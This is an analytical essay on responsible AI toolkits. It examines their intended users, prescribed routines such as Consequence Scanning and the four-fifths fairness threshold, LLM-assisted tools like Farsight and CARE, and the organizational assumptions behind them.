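Researchers can now use an existing list of tools instead of searching for their own. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 938 tools held on 17 July 2025 in the online catalogue of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They kept the OECD's labels without checking them, and acknowledge that their results depend on which tools the catalogue includes.

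The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is open to submissions, which the OECD says it does not vet. In August 2026 the entries included a program that looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, one of Amazon's AI models, and two listings for the same Australian government platform. The catalogue is a good place to find candidates, but an analyst would still have to screen them with rules like those of 2021.

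Government playbooks would need more room in a selection made now than they got in 2021. The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) gives civil servants ten principles and guidance on choosing, buying and deploying AI. It expands a January 2024 framework for generative AI.

The playbook is still online, but its status is unclear. In an answer of 20 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that a newer AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" it. Yet according to the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*, officials planned to update the playbook's section on buying AI that April. An analyst should include the playbook and ask a civil servant which document people are actually told to follow. It also makes sense to save a dated copy, since the next version may have another name.

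Templates tied to legislation are a newer kind of candidate. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form in all 24 official EU languages. Ayling and Chapman excluded legislation, and Crockett and colleagues excluded legal frameworks, but a fill-in form is much closer to a worksheet than to a statute, so the template belongs in the sample even if the Act does not. Its search ranking matters little, because providers must publish the summary by law and anyone can read what they wrote.

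Other kits are voluntary but help organizations meet a legal duty. The AI Act requires some organizations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides that assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire. The guide is mainly for public authorities, but any organization can use it.

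Tools for generative AI are the most obvious gap, since the 2021 sample predates ChatGPT. Many of the sample's code libraries compare a model's decisions across groups of people, which is little help with a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice. The OECD catalogue includes Google's toolkit for developers who build on open models such as Gemma. The toolkit offers safety classifiers, which are programs for catching harmful text, and guidance on testing for safety, fairness and factual accuracy. Another entry, from August 2026, is an open-source toolkit that also covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It ties the decision to release a system to testing, deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and human review.

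As of April 2026, the list of responsible AI tools from LF AI & Data, a foundation that supports open-source AI projects, includes only free, open-source tools that are ready or nearly ready to install. This rules out almost every card deck, worksheet and playbook. The list would be a quick way to find more toolkits, but a sample taken from it alone would make responsible AI work look like a programmer's job because of how the tools were selected.

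New toolkits also take time to read. Wong and colleagues had nine toolkits per person, and a team of the same size that added ten from 2026 would probably have to drop some of the older ones. The code libraries are the best candidates, since at least six of the 12 do much the same job of measuring gaps between groups.

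## Working out whom a toolkit expects to use it

The makers of a toolkit usually name an audience, and an analyst should begin by copying down their exact words, however vague. Google offers its Fairness Indicators library to "Teams", which rules out hardly anyone. The next step is to set that label aside and go through the instructions one at a time, noting what a person would need in order to follow each of them. Most of the requirements fall under six headings:

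- skills, such as writing code or calming a heated meeting
- software that she must already have, or that her company must already run
- vocabulary that the makers leave unexplained
- data that she must be able to see, including data that other departments keep
- time, counting work that the makers mention only in passing, such as consulting the people a system affects
- authority to change the product, or at least to delay it, when the answers are bad

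The imagined user is whoever meets all these requirements. Google designed Fairness Indicators to work with TensorFlow, its machine learning software, so the most likely user is someone who already works with TensorFlow. Writing each requirement next to the passage that implies it lets another reader check the inference. Some toolkits need more than one list, because one person installs the software, several others answer the questions and a manager reads the result.

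A toolkit's stated audience and its imagined user often differ. Makers lose nothing by claiming a broad audience, and a company promoting its toolkit has little reason to narrow it. Makers also tend not to notice requirements that they meet themselves. Job titles are vague too. At a start-up, one data scientist may collect the data, train the model and switch it off when it goes wrong. At a large bank, a data scientist may receive a table from one department and pass a finished model to another. A toolkit "for data scientists" is addressed to both, but its instructions may make sense only at the start-up.

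### The audiences of the 27 toolkits

Developers and data scientists are the most common audiences in the sample that Wong and colleagues studied, with six toolkits each, followed by designers with five. Three toolkits address technology professionals or "builders", three address product and implementation teams, two address analysts, and one addresses user experience teams. Few address the people who supervise this work, with two for managers and one for executives. Outside companies, three toolkits address policymakers, three address advocates, and one addresses community groups.

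These numbers overlap because a toolkit can have several audiences. Google's Model Cards counts toward developers, analysts, policymakers, advocates and users, and it is the only toolkit in the "users" category. A single web page that lists many audiences can therefore make a sample look more open to outsiders than it is.

The makers also give people different ethical work depending on their jobs. Engineers and data scientists get specifications to meet and statistical tests to run. Executives and board members hear about business risk and about ethics as a way to stand out from competitors. The integrate.ai guide, for instance, has executives set incentives and settle stalemates. The instructions for engineers are by far the most precise.

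Outsiders mostly supply or receive information. In Microsoft's Harms Modeling exercise, the product team is supposed to seek information from people whom the system might harm. The ideal group for the exercise itself, however, is developers, designers, decision-makers and others who build the technology. Google presents Model Cards as a way for advocacy groups to understand how AI affects their communities. In either case, someone refused a loan might give an interview or read a report, but she would have no say in the model. Toolkit makers can't give her power over another company's product, but they could include a step that requires the product team to answer her objections. Wong and colleagues found little of that kind.

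### Reading Deon line by line

Deon is a small program that adds a list of 21 ethics questions to a data science project. The user runs it by typing a command. Its documentation, DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, names the audience in its title and describes the users as "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done", so the stated audience already has some authority.

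The software requirements are light for a data scientist. She needs the programming language Python and one line of typing, and she can put the questions straight into the notebook file where she does her analysis. A lawyer or product manager will probably give up at the installation instructions, even though the questions are in fairly plain English and anyone can read them on the website. The program can also save the questions as a web page, which a data scientist could send to colleagues.

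The questions require much more than Python.

| Item in Deon | What the user must know | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Informed consent | How each person's data came into the project, and what they agreed to | Refuse data that people didn't knowingly provide |
| A.4 Downstream bias mitigation | Which groups to compare, and whether the company may record who belongs to them | Get the company to collect facts such as race or gender |
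| B.2 Right to be forgotten | Every place where the company keeps a person's records | Have someone build a way to delete them |
| C.1 Missing perspectives | Which communities the system affects, and who could speak for them | Spend time, and perhaps money, talking to them |
| D.2 Fairness across groups | What "disparate error rates" are | Test the model and alter it |
| E.2 Redress | How the team would find out about harm | Get the organization to discuss a response |
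| E.3 Roll back | How the model connects to the live product | Switch it off, or reach someone who can |

Item D.2 is the easiest for a data scientist to handle at her own desk, but only if somebody has already dealt with A.4. Without a record of which applicants are women, she can't compare the lender's errors for women and men, and another department may have decided years ago not to keep one. Item A.3 also discourages keeping one, since it calls for collecting and exposing as little personal information as possible. DrivenData doesn't rank the two items, so the user has to weigh privacy against the ability to detect discrimination, and would be wise to involve a lawyer.

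The question in E.2 is whether "we" have discussed with "our organization" a plan for cases in which "users are harmed". So "we" are a data science team, and the people who would approve the plan are elsewhere in the organization. The word "users" is also ambiguous, since the user of a loan model is arguably the loan officer, while the person it harms is the applicant. DrivenData probably means anyone the model affects, but a hurried team could answer yes without having any plan for applicants.

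Together, the items suit a senior data scientist on a small team that gathers its own data, runs its own model and has colleagues who listen. DrivenData acknowledges in its documentation that data scientists alone shouldn't decide what is ethical, and that conversations about ethics should be part of a wider commitment by the organization. It also lets teams delete items or write their own list. But none of the 21 questions mentions a manager or a lawyer, so a junior data scientist who reaches an item she can't settle has to work out for herself whom to ask.

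### A toolkit for people outside the project

The Washington State branch of the American Civil Liberties Union publishes the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for organizations that want the public to have a say in the technologies their government adopts. It is the only toolkit in Wong and colleagues' sample meant for community groups. It consists of a flowchart, a map of the parts of an automated system, a fill-in-the-blank worksheet and a list of questions for officials.

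*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes how the toolkit's intended users changed. In January 2019 the team, mostly from the University of Washington, proposed a tool for policymakers with a checklist of red flags. The team's earlier research supported this choice. It had found that Seattle staff carrying out the city's surveillance law didn't regard any of their technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The team's civil rights partner wanted to strengthen community organizers instead, and by June 2019 the team had made organizers the intended users. In July, community participants asked for a less technical toolkit. In August, panels of people from communities that surveillance had harmed pointed out further barriers, and the team shortened the materials.

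A group of data scientists who also commented preferred, by contrast, rich descriptions with correct terms such as "clustering" and "classification", which easily overwhelmed the community members. The toolkit ended up with less about machine learning and more about how people use the systems.

*An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished toolkit. The team's partners were the ACLU branch, the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans. The team paid the panelists, who were activists for racial justice, immigrants' rights and formerly incarcerated people.

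The change of user affected nearly everything in the toolkit. A data scientist using Deon knows that her project contains a model, but a resident looking at a license plate reader may see only a camera. The flowchart helps the resident work out whether software is also reading the plates and matching them against a list. On the worksheet, the ACLU of Washington asks for "best guesses" and whatever is easy to find online, because residents have no access to internal documents. A data scientist would be expected to know where her data came from.

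The questions are also about different people's work. A team using Deon considers whether it has tested its own model for fairness. A resident using the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit asks an official what evidence there is, apart from the manufacturer's claims, that someone has independently tested the system's accuracy. She doesn't need statistics for this, but she does need to recognize an evasive answer. The partners wanted tough questions that officials could answer. The ACLU of Washington also tells readers that some systems are too invasive or risky by design, and that this is reason enough to reject them. Deon has no question about whether to build the model at all.

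Residents can use the toolkit without any authority over the product, but it still assumes that officials have to listen to them. Seattle's 2017 surveillance law provides for this with a public list of technologies, a report on each one and a chance to comment before the city council decides. In a city without such a law, residents could ask the same questions and get no reply. The designers also reduced the number of questions about privacy and data security because Seattle already had policies on them, so groups elsewhere may need to add some. The toolkit is only in English because the team couldn't find money for translation, although immigrants are among the people it is meant to help.

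A month after the toolkit's release in May 2020, members of the local civil rights coalition who were new to the toolkit tried it in a one-hour video call. They applied it to three technologies, including a face recognition app, and reported that they could follow it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the designers joined the call, chose the technologies and introduced each one, so a group that downloads the files and starts alone has a harder task.

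### When the audience is "everyone"

A model card describes a model's purpose and limitations and gives performance figures for different groups of people. When Wong and colleagues collected their toolkits in 2021, Google was offering Model Cards to experts and non-experts alike. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They listed seven kinds of reader, including policymakers and people affected by a model, and hoped that affected people could use a card to understand the model better or to pursue a remedy.

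Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, is written for someone else. It gives four error rates for each group, with confidence intervals "calculated with bootstrap resampling", a statistical term the card doesn't explain. If the lender published a card like this, a refused applicant who could read it might learn how often the model makes mistakes about people of her age and sex, but she wouldn't learn how to appeal. The closest thing in the template is a line on where to send questions or comments. Mitchell and colleagues left it to future work to study how different readers interpret the cards.

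Some later evidence suggests that the cards suit engineers best. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant compared the standard card to a summary of an academic paper. Another thought it "fantastic" for an engineer but couldn't tell what the engineer's client would need. These are individual remarks, but they fit what the template requires. Puhlfürß (2025) also observes in *Model Cards Revisited* that model card users are often developers themselves.

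Google has since revised its claim, and its *Model Cards* page now describes the cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", adding that companies, regulators and end users may still find them useful. The stated audience is now much closer to the imagined user, which is more honest but does not help the refused applicant.

One document can sometimes serve several audiences, and a claim that it does is more credible when its makers have tested it with each of them. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a test in which 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a report. The developers gave the card 67 on a 100-point usability scale and the report 59. Participants liked that they could grasp the card's main points quickly, though some found it too simple for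 complex decisions.

Another solution is to keep one set of records and present it differently to each audience. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that gives researchers and policy readers separate views of more than 100,000 published test results for AI models. However, the website can't fill in details that were never reported, and 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

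### The case for specialized tools

A technical audience is not a fault in itself. A data scientist trying to find out why a model rejects more women than men needs software that calculates error rates. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit would be nearly useless to her, and that is no criticism of it. Makers who know their users well can skip the basics and fit the tool to what those users can change.

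Another reason for specialization, according to Kuehnert and colleagues, is that the people involved in an AI system differ in their education, how they frame problems and how they communicate, so not everyone can use every tool. The Seattle designers found that wording the data scientists considered accurate confused the organizers, while simpler wording risked misrepresenting the technology.

A stronger complaint is that most of the tools Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed serve designers and developers, while few serve leaders, end users or affected communities. This is a good reason to make more tools for those groups, but not to simplify a code library for people who will never run it.

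A technical tool deserves criticism when its makers claim too much for it. Such overclaiming is part of the mismatch that Wong and colleagues reported, in which many makers call for all kinds of people to take part but offer tools useful mainly to programmers. Deon compares fairly well because DrivenData names the tool's audience and warns that data scientists shouldn't decide alone.

Specialized tools also leave gaps between them that people have to fill. Suppose a data scientist runs a code library and finds that the lender's model wrongly refuses more women than men. The manager who decides on the release needs to know what that means for customers, and the women need to know how to challenge a refusal. The library produces a table of error rates, which somebody has to explain to both.

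## Reconstructing the routine a toolkit prescribes

Once an analyst knows whom the makers had in mind, the next job is to work out what they wanted that person to do. This means going through the instructions again and copying out, in order, every verb addressed to the user, such as "list", "run" or "discuss". The results go under seven headings:

1. Trigger: the event that starts the routine, such as a new feature or an approaching release.
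2. Steps: what people do, in order.
3. Roles: who does each step, and who only attends or receives the result.
4. Time: how long each step takes, counting any work between meetings.
5. Output: what exists at the end that didn't exist before, such as a score, a list or a signed form.
6. Stopping point: the condition that lets people regard the work as finished.
7. Bad result: what somebody must do if the answers are bad, and who that somebody is.

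Where the makers give no answer, the analyst should write "blank." This takes some discipline, because people fill gaps from experience without noticing. Someone who has worked at a company with a release committee will read a checklist and assume that such a committee sees it.

A worksheet can leave out many details, such as the size of the room, without harm. A reader can find the omissions that matter by imagining two teams that give identical answers about the lender's loan model, after which one team releases the model and the other scraps it. If both teams have followed the instructions exactly, the toolkit's makers have left the release decision to the organization.

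### Consequence Scanning, step by step

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* is a British workshop for product teams. Its makers present it as a practice within Agile, a style of software development in which teams work in short cycles with regular meetings. The team answers three questions about its product: what the intended and unintended consequences are, which positive ones to focus on, and which ones to mitigate. The makers say the workshop takes little preparation or expertise.

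The kit contains a manual, prompts, case studies and a single sheet for running the session. The sheet, Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, lists eight steps in two phases. Suppose the lender's team is about to let a model refuse applicants without involving a loan officer. In the first phase, someone explains the purpose of the meeting and posts the intended consequences, such as quicker answers. Everyone then thinks quietly about what else could happen and posts notes. The team groups similar notes, then has a second quiet period to add ideas prompted by the first batch.

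In the second phase, the team sorts the consequences into those it can act on, those it can influence and those it can only monitor. People vote with dots on which positive consequences to focus on and which other consequences to mitigate. They discuss what the actionable consequences mean for the product, look for quick wins, assign responsibilities and, as the last step, thank everyone.

The table uses the kit's web page and this sheet. A blank means only that these two documents don't settle the point, but the longer manual may do so.

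| Heading | What the makers prescribe | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new product idea, planning of the product's future, or work on a new feature | Any session after release |
| Steps | Eight, in a fixed order | None |
| Roles | Participants write, sort, vote and discuss | Who runs the session, who must attend, who settles a disagreement |
| Time | Two quiet periods | The length of every step |
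| Output | A log of the answers, with someone responsible for acting, which feeds into the team's list of pending work | Who checks the log later |
| Stopping point | The end of the discussion | How a team can tell that it has missed something serious |
| Bad result | Act, influence or monitor | When to delay or abandon the product |

The last blank is the most important. A team may discover that its model will probably refuse most people who have recently changed jobs. The team would complete the workshop correctly whether it cancelled the release or put this finding under "act", made the product manager responsible for a fix, and released on schedule.

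Writing out the steps also shows that their order matters. The team sorts the consequences by how much control it has over them before it votes on which to mitigate, and the discussion prompt covers only the consequences it can act on. If the worst consequence depends on another department, the team may file it under "influence" and never discuss it. For example, the lender's marketing staff may choose to advertise mostly to people in financial trouble. The vote has another weakness, since dots measure how many people in the room are worried. If only one participant knows what happens to refused applicants, her note could easily finish last.

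Other organizations have supplied some of the missing details. *Consequence Scanning*, in a design team's handbook called the Murray Design Playbook, sets the session at 45 minutes to an hour and lists the participants as developers, people who speak for users, possibly some actual users, and people "who can make decisions that stick". The discussion covers the "influence" group as well as the "act" group, which partly fixes the problem with the order. Salesforce's *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* adds preparatory work and a separate meeting to put the fixes on the product's schedule. A British government team describes a one-hour session in *Consequence scanning* (2023) and accepts that it can't eliminate every risk of a product open to all.

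These additions suggest that Doteveryone was right to leave the length and guest list open, since it intended teams to adapt the event to how they already work. But someone studying a company should find out which version its staff use. An employee following Murray's version would expect a decision-maker in the room, while an employee with only the single sheet would have no reason to invite one.

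### A number that ends the work

A workshop ends when participants have nothing left to discuss or run out of time, while the routine for a code library can end when a number meets a threshold. The best-known such threshold comes from American hiring.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the four-fifths rule to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. An investigator divides the selection rate of the group that does worse by that of the group that does better. If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring procedure puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it.

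Suppose a program that screens job applicants selects 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, so the program falls below the guideline's threshold of 0.80. If it selects 37 women instead, the ratio is 0.37 / 0.45 = 0.82, and the program passes. Selecting 36 women rather than 35 raises the ratio from 0.78 to exactly 0.80, so a single applicant can change the result.

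Now suppose the program screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 450 and 370. The ratio is still 0.82, but a gap of eight percentage points is much harder to put down to luck in a group this large. A z-test checks this by dividing the gap by the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. Across both groups the program selects 820 of 2,000 people, a rate of 0.41, so the working is:

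typical chance gap = √(0.41 × 0.59 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022

z = (0.45 − 0.37) / 0.022 ≈ 3.6

Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant when z exceeds about 1.96. If the program treated both groups alike, a z that large would occur by chance about one time in 20, and a z of 3.6 less than one time in 3,000. With only 100 people in each group, the typical chance gap is 0.070 and z is about 1.2, so the same eight-point gap could easily be an accident.

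| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths guideline | z | Significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 | Flagged | 2.2 | Yes |
| 45 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 0.82 | Passes | 1.2 | No |
| 450 of 1,000 | 370 of 1,000 | 0.82 | Passes | 3.6 | Yes |

The guideline can also err in the other direction. Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, which suggests adverse impact against women, but if the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would suggest adverse impact against men. The 1978 guidelines allowed for both kinds of error. Smaller differences could count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger ones might not count if the numbers were small.

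Companies such as pymetrics built the four-fifths threshold into software. Pymetrics assessed job candidates on 80 traits and compared them with an employer's top performers. According to InfoQ (2018), it released its testing code as open source out of a sense of social responsibility. A user of the library, *audit-AI*, supplies each person's group and model score, and the library reports which tests the model passes. In the documentation's example, a model selects between 24 and 27 percent of people in each of four ethnic groups of 1,000. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.889, which is above four-fifths, so the model passes that test.

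The library also runs significance tests, so it would catch the case of 450 men and 370 women. A user would still have to decide what to do with a model that passes one test and fails another. The documentation says the right thresholds depend on the field, but its examples of models the library could test include credit scores, home loans and a prisoner's likelihood of reoffending. A lender who accepted the default threshold would be testing a loan model against a rule of thumb for hiring.

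Pymetrics also wrongly describes the four-fifths ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Raghavan and Kim show that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look into, and that courts have generally declined to use it as the legal test. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of discrimination. In 2023 the commission repeated that the ratio was no substitute for a test of statistical significance. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) found that popular fairness toolkits had built in the 0.8 threshold but dropped the legal qualifications.

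Writing out the two routines side by side shows more clearly what was lost. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer with a low ratio had to show by professional standards that the test was a valid way to choose staff. In court, once there is statistical evidence, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business as well. On audit-AI's main documentation page, the routine ends with the test results and a chart, and the heading for a bad result has no text under it.

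A passing result is also a problem, because it lets people stop checking. A program that picked applicants at random would usually pass the four-fifths test with a large pool, though it wouldn't be a sensible way to hire. Raghavan and Kim worry especially about developers who use such a test as a target while building a model, since people can game a target. In the flagged example above, the employer could pass without selecting any more women by cutting the number of men selected from 45 to 37, which raises the ratio to 0.81.

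Still, a threshold result is harder to dismiss than a concern raised in a workshop. A manager can't easily talk away a ratio of 0.67 reported by a junior analyst, whereas a sticky note about unfairness to women may get fewer dot votes than one about slow loading times. But the team runs into trouble if it stops after checking the threshold.

The legal basis for the 0.8 threshold may also change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. If the commission rescinds them, a library that cites it as the authority for 0.8 will be out of date, but the code will still pass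 and fail models by the same threshold.

### From a finished routine to a different decision

A log of consequences or a ratio changes nothing until somebody acts on it. A toolkit's theory of change is its stated or implied account of how using it leads to a different decision or outcome. An analyst can write it as a chain that names who learns something, whom they tell, and who then decides differently. Where a link names no one, the table usually has a blank too. Wong and colleagues found three such theories in the 27 toolkits they studied.

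In many of the toolkits, change begins with individual reflection. The makers use oaths or private exercises to make practitioners more aware of ethical problems, and expect them to change the design as a result. Deon's makers, for example, want to remind developers who already have influence over data science. The approach depends on that influence. If a data scientist becomes convinced that the lender's model is unfair but has no say over its release, that awareness won't change the outcome.

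Other makers expect change to come from team discussion. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is meant to get a team talking about risk, and the design firm IDEO's AI Ethics Cards suggest that a worried person will probably find that a colleague has had similar thoughts. That may be true in a friendly team, but Wong and colleagues point out that it offers little to someone whose colleagues disagree and who may keep quiet under social pressure. IDEO also wants any team member to feel free to raise a "Pause flag" at any time. This is closer to a rule for stopping than anything on the Consequence Scanning sheet, but an analyst would want to know who can end the pause.

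The third theory relies on outside pressure. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit helps campaigners question officials, while the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit helps government agencies respond to public and press demands. Of the 27 toolkits, only Design Ethically includes resources for workplace organizing, through which employees could put collective pressure on their own company. Other toolkit makers may talk of empowering staff, but employers would have to grant that power.

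Consequence Scanning belongs with the discussion toolkits, but its routine has more steps than most because the team also assigns responsibilities and adds the work to its list of pending tasks. Whoever sets the priorities decides whether a task ever reaches the top of that list.

Much of the work the 27 toolkits prescribe is technical. Amazon's SageMaker measures bias during data collection, training and monitoring, and other libraries plug into programming tools such as Spark or TensorFlow. The makers of some toolkits call fairness a sociotechnical problem, meaning one that involves people and institutions as well as software, but most of them supply help with the software. Wong and colleagues name the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, Consequence Scanning and Microsoft's Community Jury among the few exceptions. The pattern partly reflects the sample, which includes many code libraries.

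*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that companies were using more toolkits and guidelines, but that these were still poorly adapted to particular products, industries and ways of working. Staff at a bank and a hospital may therefore follow the same steps but have to work out for themselves how to apply them to their own work.

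### Solutionism, and toolkits that admit their limits

Wong and colleagues also found that many toolkits involve some solutionism, the belief that the right tool or process can solve an ethical problem. One library produces a "Bias Report" that, its makers explain, will rate a model as fair if all the fairness metrics are fair. This description of the software is accurate but nearly uninformative. It becomes solutionist if a manager takes the "fair" rating as a judgment about how the lender treats people.

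Even without numbers, a workshop's makers may imply that a company needs only one more activity or discussion prompt, when the harm comes from its business model. If a lender makes most of its money from late fees, its team could scan for consequences every Friday and never address the main one. The makers of a one-hour workshop shouldn't be blamed for failing to reform the lender, but it is fair to check whether they let participants conclude that the product shouldn't exist.

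Some makers are frank about what their tools can't do. IBM writes in the documentation for AI Fairness 360 that the toolkit's metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". Google's What-If Tool lets people adjust a model and see how different definitions of fairness affect its decisions. Google writes in the documentation that no single definition is right and that humans should choose, and then promotes the tool as a way to make those difficult decisions.

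Wong and colleagues list both of these toolkits among those that state their limits, and also among those that imply technical tools alone can achieve fairness. These findings are compatible because a warning in the introduction doesn't change the steps. An analyst should therefore check whether each stated limit appears in the table of the routine, since one that doesn't requires no action from the user. If IBM's users had to write down which aspects of fairness the metrics had missed before they could finish, the warning would appear under steps and output.

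Such warnings are still useful. A data scientist can show them to a manager who wants to announce that the model is now free of bias, and they guard against the disappointment Wong and colleagues expect when people believe a tool has solved a problem and then find it hasn't.

### When a language model carries out the steps

In the routines described so far, people do the thinking and use software for the arithmetic. Some newer tools use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for part of the thinking.

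An early example is Farsight, which Zijie Wang, Chinmay Kulkarni and colleagues, including Michael Madaio of the 27-toolkit study, presented in 2024. It is for people who build an AI application by writing a prompt, a set of instructions to a language model. Farsight uses the prompt to find news articles about AI incidents relevant to the planned application. A language model then suggests how people might use the application, whom it might affect and what harm it might do, and the developer can edit the suggestions. In a study with 42 such developers, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. That is a good result, because the tool could have made them put less thought into finding harms themselves, but identifying a harm is only the first step in a theory of change.

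Farsight also changes what starts the routine. Its suggestions appear while the developer is writing the prompt, so nobody has to book a room or persuade a manager. However, the developer may be alone when reading them.

Consequence Scanning now also has a software descendant, an online tool from the Open Data Institute (ODI) called CARE. ODI's *Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE)* covers version 3.2.2. A user describes a project, identifies its consequences, determines the risks and plans actions, then downloads a risk register, a table of the risks and what the organization will do about them. Paying members can get AI help ranging from suggestions to a "full assessment". Earlier ODI technical documentation names OpenAI's GPT as the model, but the institute now refers only to a compatible model, whose provider may change.

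CARE also makes colleagues optional. The original workshop needs a group, because one person can't hold a vote or be prompted by a colleague's notes. Every CARE account, free or paid, lets people collaborate, but one person can also complete the whole scan alone. A paying member working alone can even have the model do most of the scan. The output would look much the same whether it came from a group, one person, or mostly the model.

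The ODI tells users to evaluate the AI's suggestions carefully before finalizing the report, and the reports that paying users download include an appendix on the AI's role. These precautions are sensible, but they change the user's job from thinking of consequences to reviewing the AI's, which takes different skills. If a model lists twenty consequences of the lender's plan, a reviewer can strike out the silly ones but will find it harder to notice one that is missing.

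Several judgments can pass to the model in this way:

- Which people count as affected. The model may think of the guarantor who has to repay a relative's loan, when the team had considered only applicants.
- How likely and how serious each harm is. A rating of "medium" can work like the 0.8 in hiring, by settling whether anyone has to do anything.
- Which remedies to consider. A model may propose clearer refusal letters when a person from the complaints desk would have proposed a human review of each refusal.
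- When the list is long enough. A tidy register looks finished, even if nobody has argued about it.

This has some advantages. A language model has been trained on accounts of far more failed products than any project team has seen, and it may raise a harm that a junior employee would keep to herself to protect her career. But it won't know that the branch in one town has lost its only Spanish-speaking adviser unless someone types that in. Writing the project description therefore becomes one of the most important steps in the routine, though the user may not realize it.

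ODI's enterprise customers can also supply their own model and write their own guidance and AI prompts for the steps. A hospital could add facts about its patients that no general toolkit would include, but a company could, deliberately or not, write prompts that limit the model to small, fixable problems. Staff who see only the suggestions would have difficulty telling whether this had happened, so an analyst should ask for the prompts along with the instructions.

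A model can't take over responsibility. It can write "product manager" in the column for who will act, but the product manager hasn't agreed to anything. In the workshop, she would at least have been present, or her colleagues would have noticed her absence.

To map such a tool, an analyst needs to record three facts about each step: whether a person, a formula or a language model does it, what the person sees before accepting the result, and whether they can continue without reading it. The analyst should also run the same project description through the tool twice, because a formula gives the same ratio each time but a language model may produce a different list. If the refused applicants with new jobs appear in only one list, the team shouldn't treat either as complete. The analyst should note the version number too, because the terms can change. ODI's *Consequence and Risk Evaluation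 (CARE) tool* includes the AI assistant in a free account, but the page for version 3.2.2 reserves it for paying users, so two analysts could examine CARE and reconstruct different routines.

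## Identifying the organization a toolkit assumes

A team can follow a toolkit's routine only if other people in the company free up an afternoon, release data and accept a later launch. Toolkit makers seldom mention these people, but an analyst can still infer much about the organization from what the instructions take for granted.

The project stage is usually the easiest part to identify, because it can be inferred from what the user needs before starting. Audit-AI needs scores from a trained model, while Consequence Scanning can begin with a product idea. Makers who claim that their toolkit suits every stage should provide different instructions for different stages. Wong and colleagues found that only a few, including IBM, did so.

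The software a toolkit works with gives more information about the company it assumes. One library in the 27-toolkit sample works inside Spark, a system for spreading calculations over many computers, so its users probably work at a company with a lot of data and engineers to manage it. Most code libraries also assume that the company controls its own model. A lender that buys credit scores from a vendor could run audit-AI on the scores, but if they failed the tests, the lender couldn't retrain the model, and the vendor might refuse to.

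For the rest, the analyst can go back through the prescribed routine and ask at each step who could say no.

| What the team needs | An instruction that requires it | Who could refuse at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Consequence Scanning takes a product team away from its other work | The product manager, who has promised a release date |
| Money | Microsoft's Community Jury brings in people from outside the company | The head of the department that pays for the project |
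| Data | Deon has an item on comparing error rates across groups | The privacy or legal staff, who control records of race and sex |
| Permission to delay | IDEO's cards let any team member raise a "Pause flag" | The executive who answers for the launch |

The next thing to check is whether the toolkit names the person who could refuse, and whether it helps the user persuade that person. A toolkit that does neither assumes that the person agrees.

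### Why the company should bother

Toolkit makers usually explain why an organization should do this work, and their reasons are a good clue to whom they expect the user to convince. Wong and colleagues describe three kinds of reasons (harm to people, risk to the organization, and opportunity), each suited to a different listener.

Toolkit makers who write about harm direct attention to people outside the company who lose out as a technology spreads, whom the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger called the "impact constituency". This works on a reader who already cares about these people and has some power to help them. Makers who write about risk address readers whose job is to protect the company. Some of their toolkits generate governance and compliance reports, which only make sense if somebody in the organization collects them. Makers who write about opportunity address executives. This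 approach fits a company where an ethics project competes with every other project for money and has to promise a return.

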